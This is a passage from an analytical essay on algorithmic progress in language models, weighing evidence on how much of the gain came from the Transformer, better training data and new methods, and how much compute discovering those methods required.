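The exponents can't be compared with those for text because the speech models minimised a different kind of loss, the average error in predicted sound features. But applying the same algebra to the ratio of the slopes gives a gain that grows as $C^{0.15}$, or about 1.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, which is slower than the 1.9-fold in text. The gain grows with compute in both cases, although the speech models used a different kind of data and a different team tuned them.

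Other earlier work found similar slopes across different methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found no difference in slope between LSTMs and another recurrent design, or between Adam and SGD. They also cite a 2022 study of machine translation in which models that mixed LSTM and Transformer parts scaled with data much as pure Transformers did. Much of the theory of scaling laws also treats the exponent as a property of the data. The two studies varied the amount of data, while the LSTM–Transformer comparison varies compute, so they don't contradict it directly. Still, they suggest that a large difference in slope would be an exception that needs strong evidence.

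### Dividing up a decade of gains

The researchers' estimate of the gains depended on compute, so to get a total for 2023 they had to decide how large a typical leading run was that year. They used a trend line through notable models, whose training compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year. In the first version of the paper, this line gave $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP for 2023. They then combined the gains that a model of that size would have over an LSTM.

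| Change | Gain at the 2023 compute level | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better split of compute between model size and amount of text (the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022) | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes, including an assumed factor of 2 for mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply, and on an ordinary scale the percentages would depend on the order in which the changes were applied. The two scale-dependent changes together give a 1,309-fold gain, and the logarithm of 1,309 is 88 per cent of the logarithm of the 3,360-fold total. The scale-independent changes are the ablated components, scaled down because their gains do not fully multiply, and the allowance for mixture of experts.

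The 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers the same history but attributes only about 20 per cent of the gain over nine years to the Transformer, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. That share follows from a roughly sevenfold gain, which the paper's formula treats as almost constant across scales. The disagreement between 20 and 72 per cent is therefore mostly about whether the Transformer's gain stays the same as scale increases, and the scaling runs are the only direct test of that for text.

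*Algorithmic progress in language models* also offers an argument against a single pivotal change. If the Transformer had been that change, progress should have slowed after 2017, but the data show no clear slowdown. However, a scale-dependent method keeps producing measured gains as long as budgets grow, so this evidence does not settle whether the Transformer was pivotal.

The 88 per cent is a share of only the gains that the researchers counted. Those gains come to a factor of 3,360, about 6.5 times smaller than the estimated 22,000, and the researchers suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations might fill the gap. If the 22,000 is right and everything missing is scale-independent, the scale-dependent share drops to about 72 per cent. Counting mixture of experts as scale-dependent would raise the share, and Forethought cites later studies in which its gain also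 grows with scale.

The first version left a gap of only a factor of 3.2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts most of the argument but finds the match too close, because the ablations leave out innovations that surely helped, especially those that let models handle long texts. An account that omits real contributions and still reaches nearly the full total probably contains an error. The latest version's lower total leaves more room for the omitted innovations. The 22,000 figure is also a weak target, because it has a wide margin of error and includes gains from better training text, which the scaling runs hold fixed.

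Even if the shares are right, they rest on two events in about a decade. Gundlach and colleagues infer that progress comes in rare jumps separated by long periods of small refinements, and that future gains may depend on finding new architectures. Two jumps are too few to estimate how often such jumps happen or how large the next one will be.

### How far the lines extend

The largest Transformer in the experiments took about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to train, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 compute level is about 65,000 times larger. The extrapolation is much longer for the LSTM, because matching a Transformer trained with that much compute would take more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, tens of millions of times more than any run in the experiments.

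The extrapolation has good support for the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues note that an earlier study with the same tokenizer and similar text found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106, a range that includes their 0.093. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 292 Transformers as part of a larger set of runs between $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ and $8.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and power laws described the results well. Nobody has published anything comparable for the plain LSTM, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling it.

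The gain can be checked indirectly at intermediate sizes. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that a Transformer from 2017 matched a 2014 recurrent model on English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain from LSTM to Transformer at 20- to 50-fold at around $10^{19}$ FLOP. The first version of the MIT paper extrapolated a gain of about 91-fold for 2017, somewhat above both. The 61-fold figure also includes other improvements made between 2014 and 2017, so the gain from the architecture alone may be lower. These comparisons make it unlikely that the gain stopped growing at the 29-fold seen in the experiments, but they are little help in judging whether it reaches the hundreds or the thousands.

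A small change in one exponent can change the answer a lot. If the LSTM's true exponent is 0.070 instead of 0.067, the new compute ratio depends on which point of the fitted line is held fixed. If the line keeps its height at $10^{17}$ FLOP, inside the measured range, the ratio for matching a Transformer of $10^{22}$ FLOP falls from about 3,200 to about 1,400. If it instead keeps the coefficient of 39.7, which fixes its height at 1 FLOP, the ratio falls to about 260.

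In Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis, the total gain also depends on the pivot, or anchor. It ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold with one anchor and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold with another. The narrower range is more sensible because a line through data should pivot near the data, and even the low end of that range is well above the hundredfold that small-scale gains add up to. The wider range is still a reason for caution about the coefficients. If the total were 17-fold, the gain would barely grow with scale, since the 7.9-fold gain measured at a loss of 5.3, doubled for mixture of experts, already gives 16.

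The claim that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is based on a measured increase in the gap from 7.9 to 29. The further claim that this advantage explains nearly all of a decade's progress depends on the figure of 3,360, which is a forecast with an uncertainty of about tenfold in each direction.

### Whether the LSTM had a fair chance

Thousands of researchers have spent years finding good settings for large Transformers. Hardly anyone has done this for LSTMs since 2017. A poorly tuned LSTM baseline could produce a shallow slope even if the design were sound.

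The MIT researchers took their LSTM settings from a careful 2017 study of models with about 10 million parameters. They then removed dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network to stop it memorising a small dataset, because web text is too plentiful to memorise. That change alone lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Such a large improvement to the standard settings suggests that there could be others. The listed settings also carry the LSTM's error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer can learn from all 128 tokens of a sequence. This was normal for LSTMs, but it limits what they can learn about connections between distant tokens.

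Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slopes. They cite the precedent of SGD, which researchers long thought far worse than Adam for Transformers until someone found the right batch size. They also kept the number of LSTM layers fixed as the models grew, arguing that the best number changes only slowly with size and that two layers did worse than one at both the smallest and largest sizes they tested. Nobody knows what the best LSTM would look like at frontier scale, and finding out would take a great deal of compute.

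The most direct evidence that recurrent networks can keep up comes from the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM from a group that includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of the inventors of the original. It has a larger memory and can process the tokens of a text in parallel during training, and it alternates its memory layers with the same kind of feed-forward layers that Transformers use. Beck and colleagues trained 380 xLSTM models to set beside their 292 Transformers, with up to 7 billion parameters. The fitted exponents were 0.046 to 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.047 to 0.050 for the Transformer, and the xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget. (These exponents are smaller than the MIT ones partly because the fits do not subtract an irreducible loss.)

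Some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops the xLSTM. Part of the xLSTM's advantage also comes from the long sequences in these experiments, 8,192 tokens in most runs, where attention requires a lot of compute. But the nearly equal slopes matter more here than which design did better, because they show that a network with a running memory does not have to scale worse than one with attention. The shallow slope of the 2017 LSTM must therefore come from some feature of that design or its training.

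The 352-fold gain is measured against the LSTM that people had in 2017. If developers had never found the Transformer, they would probably have improved the LSTM instead, and some of those improvements might have steepened its slope. The figure therefore overstates how much attention in particular contributed. The old LSTM is still a reasonable baseline for a history of how methods improved, because the redesign that fixed it is itself later algorithmic progress.

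### What a count of FLOP leaves out

The ablations show small gains partly because they measure only the number of operations. RMSNorm barely changes the FLOP needed to reach a given loss, but it runs faster than the older formula, by 7 to 64 per cent in the study that introduced it. FlashAttention organises the attention calculation so that the chip spends less time moving data, which saves time and energy without changing the operations. Gundlach and colleagues list both as improvements that their measure misses, along with methods for splitting a model across many chips and changes that make training less likely to fail.

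*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives rough estimates for some of these gains. FlashAttention alone made certain training set-ups three times faster in wall-clock time. Careful engineering for a given set of chips might give something like a 20-fold gain over a hasty first implementation, though this gain is limited by the maximum number of operations a chip can do per second. Much of the work also just keeps efficiency from falling as developers move to larger clusters. If a company works hard to keep its chips as busy on a cluster ten times the size, outsiders see ten times the compute and no algorithmic progress.

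The omission of long texts is more serious. The original form of attention needs so much memory on long inputs that the chips are mostly idle, and several later redesigns reduced the memory with little loss of quality. A test on sequences of 128 tokens cannot measure this benefit. These redesigns could greatly help a developer whose models process whole books, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

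Measured by wall-clock training time, the LSTM would also fall further behind, because it cannot make full use of a large cluster. The Transformer's gain in training time therefore probably grows faster than $C^{0.28}$, and some of the small improvements of recent years would no longer look small.

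## The view that most of the gain came from better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so their experiments could not measure the contribution of better text. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, thinks it has contributed more than better methods have. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) proposes dividing AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of calling everything that compute does not explain "algorithmic".

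### Millidge's argument

Millidge argues from experience in the field, without measurements, that developers hardly changed their core methods between 2022 and 2024. In this view, they made models and datasets larger and improved the training text. The largest exception is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which depends on having suitable problems.

The main example compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). They have almost the same architecture and training set-up, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge thinks a developer using only text like Llama 2's would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match it. Qwen3 learned from more text, much of it synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions close to what benchmarks test. Millidge also expects that a model of GPT-4's size would do much worse on every benchmark if it were trained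 only on text like GPT-3's. Nobody has released such a model, so outsiders can easily mistake gains from data for gains from scale.

Millidge likens the gain from better data to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next, and to a child coached for one exam since birth. Llama 2 would probably still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't cover them. Gains from targeted text may be smaller on other tasks. Epoch AI thinks this possibility justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, since models do generalise to some extent.

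Comparing published models alone rarely shows whether a gain came from better data or better methods. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common benchmark with about a tenth of their compute. The commenter took this as a sign of better methods, but Gopher's training data could explain the result equally well, since it included about 2.1 terabytes of books, roughly 20 times as much as the other two families had.

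### Distillation and synthetic data

Developers also generate training text with other models, often through distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of its teacher model, BERT, with 3 per cent of the training compute. By the usual measure of algorithmic progress, that is a gain of more than thirtyfold.

That count leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Anyone without a trained BERT would need 103 per cent of BERT's compute to get DistilBERT, so distillation saves compute only once the larger model exists. Distillation also doesn't extend what the largest runs can achieve. If the largest run so far took $10^{25}$ FLOP, distillation lets others match that model with less compute, but it does not let anyone surpass it with $10^{25}$ FLOP.

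One reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argued that distillation gives a single boost when developers first adopt it, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. The reply was that a stronger teacher model makes a better student of the same size, so the size needed for a given score keeps falling. Both can be true, but then the continuing gain comes from better teachers. If the teachers improve because their developers use more compute, gains from one company's larger training runs are measured as another company's algorithmic progress.

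The same reader would count synthetic data as algorithmic, since better algorithms produce it. Software also does most of the filtering of web text, so the line between data and algorithms is partly a matter of convention.

Distillation can't explain all the estimates of rapid progress. Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very rapid progress. However, capabilities kept rising in a recent year when training compute grew little, and Epoch thinks better data explains this better than scale-dependent methods do.

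### Why loss cannot rank training texts

Researchers normally measure loss on held-out text from the same source as the training text, and some sources are more predictable than others. A model trained and tested on encyclopaedia articles can have a lower loss than a better model trained and tested on forum posts. The irreducible loss differs between datasets, so subtracting one fixed number does not make the losses comparable. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data partly for this reason.

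Testing every model on one fixed text makes the numbers comparable, but it favours the model whose training text most resembles the test. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham note that the OpenAI loss record tests all 13 models on text from the company's own codebase. Adding more code to the training text would lower that loss even if the model became no better at anything else.

How much of past progress better data can explain also depends on how progress is measured. *Algorithmic progress in language models* measured progress by loss on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that better training text helps only slightly with predicting a fixed corpus. If that is right, better data explains little of the 22,000-fold estimate, and Millidge's argument applies mainly to progress on benchmarks.

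### Crossing seven recipes with seven corpora

Millidge suggested settling the question by training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on text from both years and with the same compute, to see whether the newer recipe or the newer text helps more. Patel and Han published a larger experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public recipe and one public corpus. A recipe covers the architecture, optimiser, starting parameter values, learning-rate schedule and similar settings. The recipes run from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

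The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, starts from scrapes of the whole web and filters the pages with a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model's performance.

Patel and Han trained combinations of recipes and corpora with budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP. The ten easy benchmarks they used for scoring form a set called OLMES and consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. To reduce the noise in the scores, they repeated runs with different random starting points. They then expressed the improvements as compute-equivalent gains, which at $10^{19}$ FLOP were:

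| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain per year | Share of the two gains, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb | 12.0 | 1.51 | 66% |
| Model recipe, GPT-2 to OLMo-2 | 3.7 | 1.24 | 34% |

The data gain is 3.24 times the recipe gain, or about two-thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale. The two gains are also nearly independent. Adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each corpus explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. A new recipe therefore helps about as much on old text as on new text, so the split depends little on which change the researcher counts first.

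An earlier rough estimate, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is broadly similar, with better data again the largest single factor. Nanochat, a small open project, matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, while GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 to train. The post guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 in this 600-fold saving, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering for particular chips for 2.5 and better data for 8.

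Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data at a factor of 3 or less, based on a large comparison of datasets in which most older web corpora were within a factor of 3 of one another, in runs of $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP. The developers of the best corpus in that comparison claimed a tenfold gain for it, close to Patel and Han's figure. So the estimate depends heavily on which two corpora a researcher compares.

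Even if the data and recipe gains multiplied in full, they would come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the threefold a year in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, and further below the roughly tenfold a year that Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses for all training. Epoch AI points out that tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. If the higher rates are right, most of the gain must have come from sources outside this experiment, such as post-training, distillation or methods that help more in larger runs.

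### Whether the experiment favours data

The choice of years makes the recipes look less important. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the experiment leaves out the switch from LSTMs, which Gundlach and colleagues consider the most valuable change. For the years after that switch, the two groups roughly agree about recipes. Gundlach and colleagues found that a modern Transformer was 1.3 to 2.7 times as efficient as one with 2017-style components, and Patel and Han's 3.7-fold gain covers more changes. Much of the dispute over where most of the gain came from is therefore about which years to count.

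The choice of benchmark may favour data. A classifier that selects text to improve performance tends to keep text that helps with whatever its makers measured. If they measured something like school-style question answering, UltraFineWeb is partly tuned to tests like OLMES, whereas the text in OpenWebText was chosen only by what Reddit users liked. A test of following a long document or writing a program might give a different ratio, and newer recipes might do better on it, since some of their changes are meant for long texts.

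The small runs could understate or overstate the gain from better data at larger scale. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of $10^{19}$ FLOP trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has enough text for that, so the experiment measures the quality of the corpora but not the advantage of having more text. A run of $10^{22}$ FLOP would need about 180 billion tokens, or 20 passes through OpenWebText, so a larger corpus would help for its size alone. But Patel and Han suspect that filtering helps large models less, because they have capacity to spare for poor text.

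Limited tuning probably held back the newer recipes. OLMo-2's settings were chosen for models with billions of parameters, while GPT-2's largest version had only 1.5 billion. The best learning rate and starting values change with model size, so the newer recipe may need more tuning to perform best at a few hundred million parameters. OLMo-2 also uses all its parameters for every token, so the 2025 recipe doesn't include mixture of experts.

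Patel and Han themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that model research has mattered mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. As runs grow, the numbers inside the network can explode or vanish, and chips run out of memory or sit idle waiting for data. A method that prevents these problems may save no FLOP in a small run, where they never arise.

Millidge takes the same view of architecture research, despite arguing that data explains most measured progress. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (Millidge, 2026) objects to the common picture of researchers trying random changes to lower the loss a little. Another post, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), lists problems that developers had to solve before they could scale up. Plain SGD could not train models reliably enough at scale, and Millidge dates the ability to scale to the introduction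 of the Adam optimizer. Developers also had to learn how to vary the learning rate and batch size during training, and to build the systems that keep a large cluster working. Millidge says those systems are now often the hardest part, since most of the other problems have been solved.

A FLOP count can miss a method's value at large scale. In the MIT ablations, SGD came close to AdamW only with small batches, but a large cluster needs much bigger ones to keep its chips busy. For a developer with thousands of chips, the choice of optimiser may therefore determine whether a run works at all, and no compute-equivalent gain exists for a method that makes an otherwise impossible run possible. Patel and Han's 3.7 is a fair estimate of how much compute newer recipes save in a small run, but it does not measure what those recipes contributed to frontier models.

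### What it takes to find better data

If better text was the main source of progress, researchers can find much of that progress cheaply. They can filter a corpus in a new way, train two small models and compare the scores. Nanochat's $73 run took three hours on eight H100 chips. If each chip did about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, that was roughly $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, so a run at Patel and Han's largest budget would cost about $20. All 49 pairings of recipe and corpus would cost about $1,000, which a university could easily afford, though that excludes repeats, tuning and the work of preparing the text.

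The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that many past improvements to training text look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that more experiments require more compute but not more data, because researchers can use the same data in every experiment.

This argument depends on corpora ranking in the same order in small runs as in large ones. If the best filter for a 300-million-parameter model is too strict for a frontier model, small experiments will lead researchers to the wrong filter, and they will need larger runs to discover the mistake.

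Small experiments also cover only part of what Millidge means by better data. Much of the recent improvement comes from paying doctors, programmers and other experts to write problems and worked solutions. Millidge estimated in 2025 that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had about $1 billion in revenue, mostly from large AI laboratories. Small laboratories cannot match that spending even if they have enough compute, and distillation requires access to a stronger model.

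Forethought argues that gains from filtering are also limited, because filtering can only raise the average quality of a corpus towards that of the best human work it contains. Beyond that level, developers have to create examples better than any that exist, for instance by having a model spend a long time on each problem, which takes scarce compute. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they think pretraining progress could stall if it turns out to be a poor substitute for new human text.

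## The view that new methods can be found with little compute

Researchers can test model designs with as little compute as they use to test training text, so some of them think a tiny fraction of a frontier run's compute is enough to find important new methods, including ones that help mainly at scale. As evidence, they cite how little compute it took to find the methods developers now rely on, above all the Transformer.

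### The compute behind the Transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, trained translation models on one machine with eight P100 graphics chips. They scored the models with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones, up to a maximum of 100. Their base model had 65 million parameters and took 12 hours to train, while their big model had 213 million and took three and a half days. They estimated compute by multiplying training time by the number of chips and by 9.5 trillion operations a second per chip, which gives $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP for the base model and $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ for the big one.

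The base Transformer scored 27.3 on English-to-German translation. The best earlier score was 26.36, from an ensemble (a group of models that translate together) that took 23 times as much compute to train. The inventors therefore did not need a series of runs at increasing scale to see that their design worked. The trend lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted years later are consistent with this. In them, the Transformer overtakes the LSTM at about $10^{13}$ FLOP, far below the compute used in any of these runs.

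The paper reports 20 English-to-German models, most of them variants with a different number of layers, attention heads or other settings. If training compute is proportional to the number of parameters, the 20 models took about $9 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP in total, and the big English-to-French model took another $2.3 \times 10^{19}$. A single H100 chip could repeat all of this training in about three days. The inventors must have used more compute than that, because the paper's note on contributions credits one of them with evaluating "countless model variants".

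### Barnett's catalogue

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the FLOP used to develop each of 36 pretraining methods and the peak speed of the developers' hardware. Each method was used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both leading open models of 2024. MIRI, which published the paper, calls it initial work.

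| Method | Year | FLOP spent on development | Hardware speed (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 85 |
| AdamW | 2017 | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 329 |
| ZeRO, which divides the optimiser's stored numbers among many chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | $9.6 \times 10^{19}$ | 1,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | Not given |
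| FlashAttention | 2022 | $6.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 2,540 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ | Not given |

The median is about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. A quarter of the methods took negligible compute, though some of these needed a lot of hardware. For example, developing ZeRO required a large cluster, but a few training steps on it are enough to show whether a model fits in memory and how fast it trains.

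Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of the methods if no project had used more FLOP than GPT-2's training did, and also about half if no project had used more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Estimates of GPT-2's training compute run from about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ to $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and between 19 and 21 of the catalogue's 36 methods used less than that. The hardware result is weaker because the catalogue gives a hardware speed for only 23 methods. Of those, 14 needed no more than eight H100s can provide, which is about 8,000 trillion operations a second. Nine of the 11 methods that took more than $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP have no hardware figure. A hardware cap would not strictly rule these methods out, but eight H100s running at peak speed would need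 nearly five months for $10^{23}$ FLOP.

The half also counts every method equally, however much progress it contributed. Thirteen of the 36 methods are mathematically equivalent to what they replaced, including FlashAttention and most ways of spreading a model over many chips. A model learns exactly the same thing with or without them, so their developers did not have to complete a training run to show that quality was preserved. Twelve of the 13 fit under the GPT-2 cap, compared with nine of the other 23. These methods save time or memory rather than operations, so they add almost nothing to algorithmic progress measured in FLOP. Several would also have little use under a hardware cap, since they exist to make large clusters usable.

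Among methods that took more than a negligible amount of compute to develop, the FLOP used also grew quickly, about 2.5-fold a year. The training compute of notable models grew faster, roughly 4.2-fold a year, so developing a method took less compute relative to training a leading model. A fixed compute cap would still exclude more methods each year. All eight methods from 2024 took more compute to develop than GPT-2 took to train, and five of the eight came from DeepSeek.

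The rise could mean that researchers are running out of methods that can be found with little compute. But the catalogue records the compute they used, not the minimum they needed, so the rise could also mean that they ran larger experiments because they had the compute to do so.

Gundlach and colleagues credit two scale-dependent changes with most of the gain up to 2023, and the catalogue lists very different amounts of compute for them. The Transformer took only $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, while the Chinchilla correction took about 2,600 times as much. DeepMind found the correction by measuring how the best split between model size and amount of training text changes with compute, which requires many runs over a wide range of sizes.

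### What the count leaves out

Published papers mostly describe the runs that worked. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) examined the complete logs of one of their own projects, a Transformer-based model for analysing grammar. Over 172 days they ran 4,789 training jobs, which took about 240,000 GPU-hours, an average of roughly 60 GPUs at a time. Training one such model took 120 GPU-hours, so the project used about 2,000 times as much compute as a single training run.

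If the Transformer's inventors had used the same multiple of their base model's compute, they would have spent about $6.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, more than three times GPT-2's total. This is only an illustration, because one project on a different problem is weak evidence of the usual ratio. Even so, that total is about 1/15,000 of the compute in a $10^{26}$ FLOP run.

The catalogue's main result also holds if its compute figures are fairly large undercounts. If every method took ten times the listed FLOP, 15 of the 36 would still fit under GPT-2's compute, and at a hundred times, 12 would, assuming in both cases that the negligible entries stay negligible. Most of those 12 are the mathematically equivalent methods, so an undercount would matter more for methods that change what a model learns.

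The compute used to train the Transformer also doesn't include the earlier work it built on. Researchers had already used attention in translation systems, nearly always together with a recurrent network. Google's previous system took $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP to train for English to French, six times as much as the big Transformer. Vaswani and colleagues could build on what such systems had shown about attention and compare their scores with published ones without training the competing models themselves.

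The catalogue also leaves out the compute used to confirm a method after its first paper. Vaswani and colleagues tested the Transformer on translation and on parsing English sentences, but they did not show that it would keep improving as a general language model hundreds or thousands of times larger. OpenAI and others showed this by training larger models. GPT-2, released two years later, took roughly 70 times as much compute as the big translation model.

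More compute does not guarantee a better method either. Strubell and colleagues describe an automated search for better Transformer designs. The search took 979 million training steps, equivalent to about 3,300 complete training runs of its base model, and the resulting design improved on the best previous English-to-German translation score by 0.1 BLEU points.

### Sorting methods by scale

Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago compared each new method with its predecessor at low and at high compute. Depending on where the method helped, they classified it as compute-independent or compute-dependent, which correspond roughly to scale-independent and scale-dependent. They set aside a third group, "compute-unlocking" methods such as those for training on many chips, whose main benefit is to make scaling possible.

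They put layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention in the independent class, and the Transformer, mixture of experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention in the dependent class. In sparse attention, each token draws on only about $\sqrt{n}$ of the earlier tokens in a text of length $n$. In multi-query attention, the parallel attention heads share one set of stored numbers, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text.

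Most of this sorting relied on published results, and the evidence is uneven. The gain reported for the Transformer, first published as 10- to 50-fold, comes from a comparison with ensembles of convolutional networks, not with LSTMs. For English-to-German translation, a single convolutional model used only about three times as much compute as the base Transformer, though it scored about two BLEU points lower.

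Multi-query attention does not fit this classification well. The group called it scale-dependent because developers adopted it widely only once models were large. Yet they cite 2019 measurements in which it cut a small translation model's time per generated token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, so its benefit was visible at small scale from the beginning. The group's own experiments measured training compute, which multi-query attention did not reduce.

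### The nanoGPT experiments

The group tested the sorting on scaled-down versions of GPT-2, using nanoGPT, a small open-source program. In the first version of their paper, *LLM-e Guess* (Foley, Guo and colleagues, 2025), they trained each model on OpenWebText for 50,000 steps, far short of the roughly 600,000 a full-size run needs. They then found the step at which each altered model reached the baseline's loss, and converted steps into FLOP by multiplying by the average share of the chip's peak speed in use.

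That conversion leaves out how long each step takes. FlashAttention raised the share from 11.3 to 15.0 per cent but also cut the training time from 330 to 250 minutes, so the number of operations hardly changed. Multiplying the share by the training time gives nearly the same result for all the runs. Correcting for this changes the published gains as follows:

| Method | Group's class | Published gain | Corrected gain |
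|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 2.24 | 2.18 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.54 | 1.43 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 0.81 | 1.08 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.03 | 3.46 |
| Multi-query attention (at 25,000 steps) | Dependent | 0.91 | 0.92 |

FlashAttention does the same arithmetic as ordinary attention, so its true gain in FLOP should be 1. The corrected figure is 0.94 at 25,000 steps and 1.08 at 50,000, and these deviations from 1 give a rough idea of the noise. Multi-query attention's figure of 0.92 is about as far from 1, so the experiment does not show that it harms small models.

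In the revised paper, the group trained models of two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and added sparse attention. The combined gain from the three independent methods fell from 3.48 in the smaller model to 1.80 in the larger one. By the group's definition, it should have stayed about the same. If the gain really halved with each doubling of model size, it would disappear at a little over 200 million parameters, yet developers use these methods or close variants in models thousands of times larger. The drop more likely came from short training runs and settings that suited one size better than the other.

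The dependent methods did not behave as expected either. Multi-query and sparse attention did worse than the baseline in the smaller model and had gains close to 1.0 in the larger one. This could be the start of a rising trend, but it is equally possible that neither method affects training loss. The gains also conflict with the losses in the same table. In the larger model, both methods finished with a lower loss than the baseline, so they must have reached the baseline's final loss in fewer steps. Neither adds operations to a step, so the group's formula should give gains above 1, but the table lists gains below 1.

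The runs therefore don't establish either class. The MIT group's comparison of old and modern Transformers is better evidence for scale-independence. The evidence that some methods help mainly at scale also comes from other studies.

### First discovery and confirmation

Members of the Chicago group drew a stronger conclusion than their experiments could support. Josephson (2025) wrote in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The first commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay calls this false. The Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all appeared in papers whose final runs took around $10^{19}$ FLOP, roughly seven orders of magnitude less than a frontier run. The commenter suspects that the first signs of success came in runs 5 to 100 times smaller still.

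The commenter mainly argues that small experiments can find a scale-dependent method as long as its gain changes predictably with scale. For example, researchers can use simple arithmetic to calculate how much memory multi-query attention saves in a large model, without training that model.

The commenter has the better evidence that new methods can first be discovered with little compute, and the revised paper's definition of "dependent" is compatible with that view. However, the three examples may not be typical. The commenter points out that they were chosen because they were large single advances, which are probably easier to find early and in small runs. Small gains are harder to tell from noise and may take more experiments to detect.

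In reply to a similar argument, Josephson argues that "small" has changed its meaning at the leading laboratories, where a small experiment can use dozens or hundreds of H100s. One hundred H100s running for a week perform about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. That is more compute than it took to develop 25 of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue. Such an experiment is tiny compared with a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP but out of reach for most universities.

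Experiments that need little compute do not necessarily favour small laboratories. The revised Chicago paper notes that a developer with a lot of compute can run far more small experiments at once, and so may find more of the scale-independent methods too. It quotes Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who describes researchers testing many ideas at small scale, trying the promising ones at medium scale and taking those that succeed into larger experiments. One guess, in another comment in the LessWrong discussion, is that cutting a laboratory's compute to a fifth while keeping the same researchers would roughly halve the speed of its algorithmic progress.

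Small experiments still produce new methods, and the optimiser Muon is a recent example. But the catalogue contains only methods that Meta or DeepSeek trusted enough to use in a large model, so someone had already spent the compute to confirm them. It also omits every method that looked useless in small runs and that nobody tried again. A design that overtakes its predecessor only above $10^{24}$ FLOP could not have entered the catalogue unless someone had predicted its advantage from smaller runs or had enough compute to see it directly.

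## The view that new methods have to be tested near the frontier

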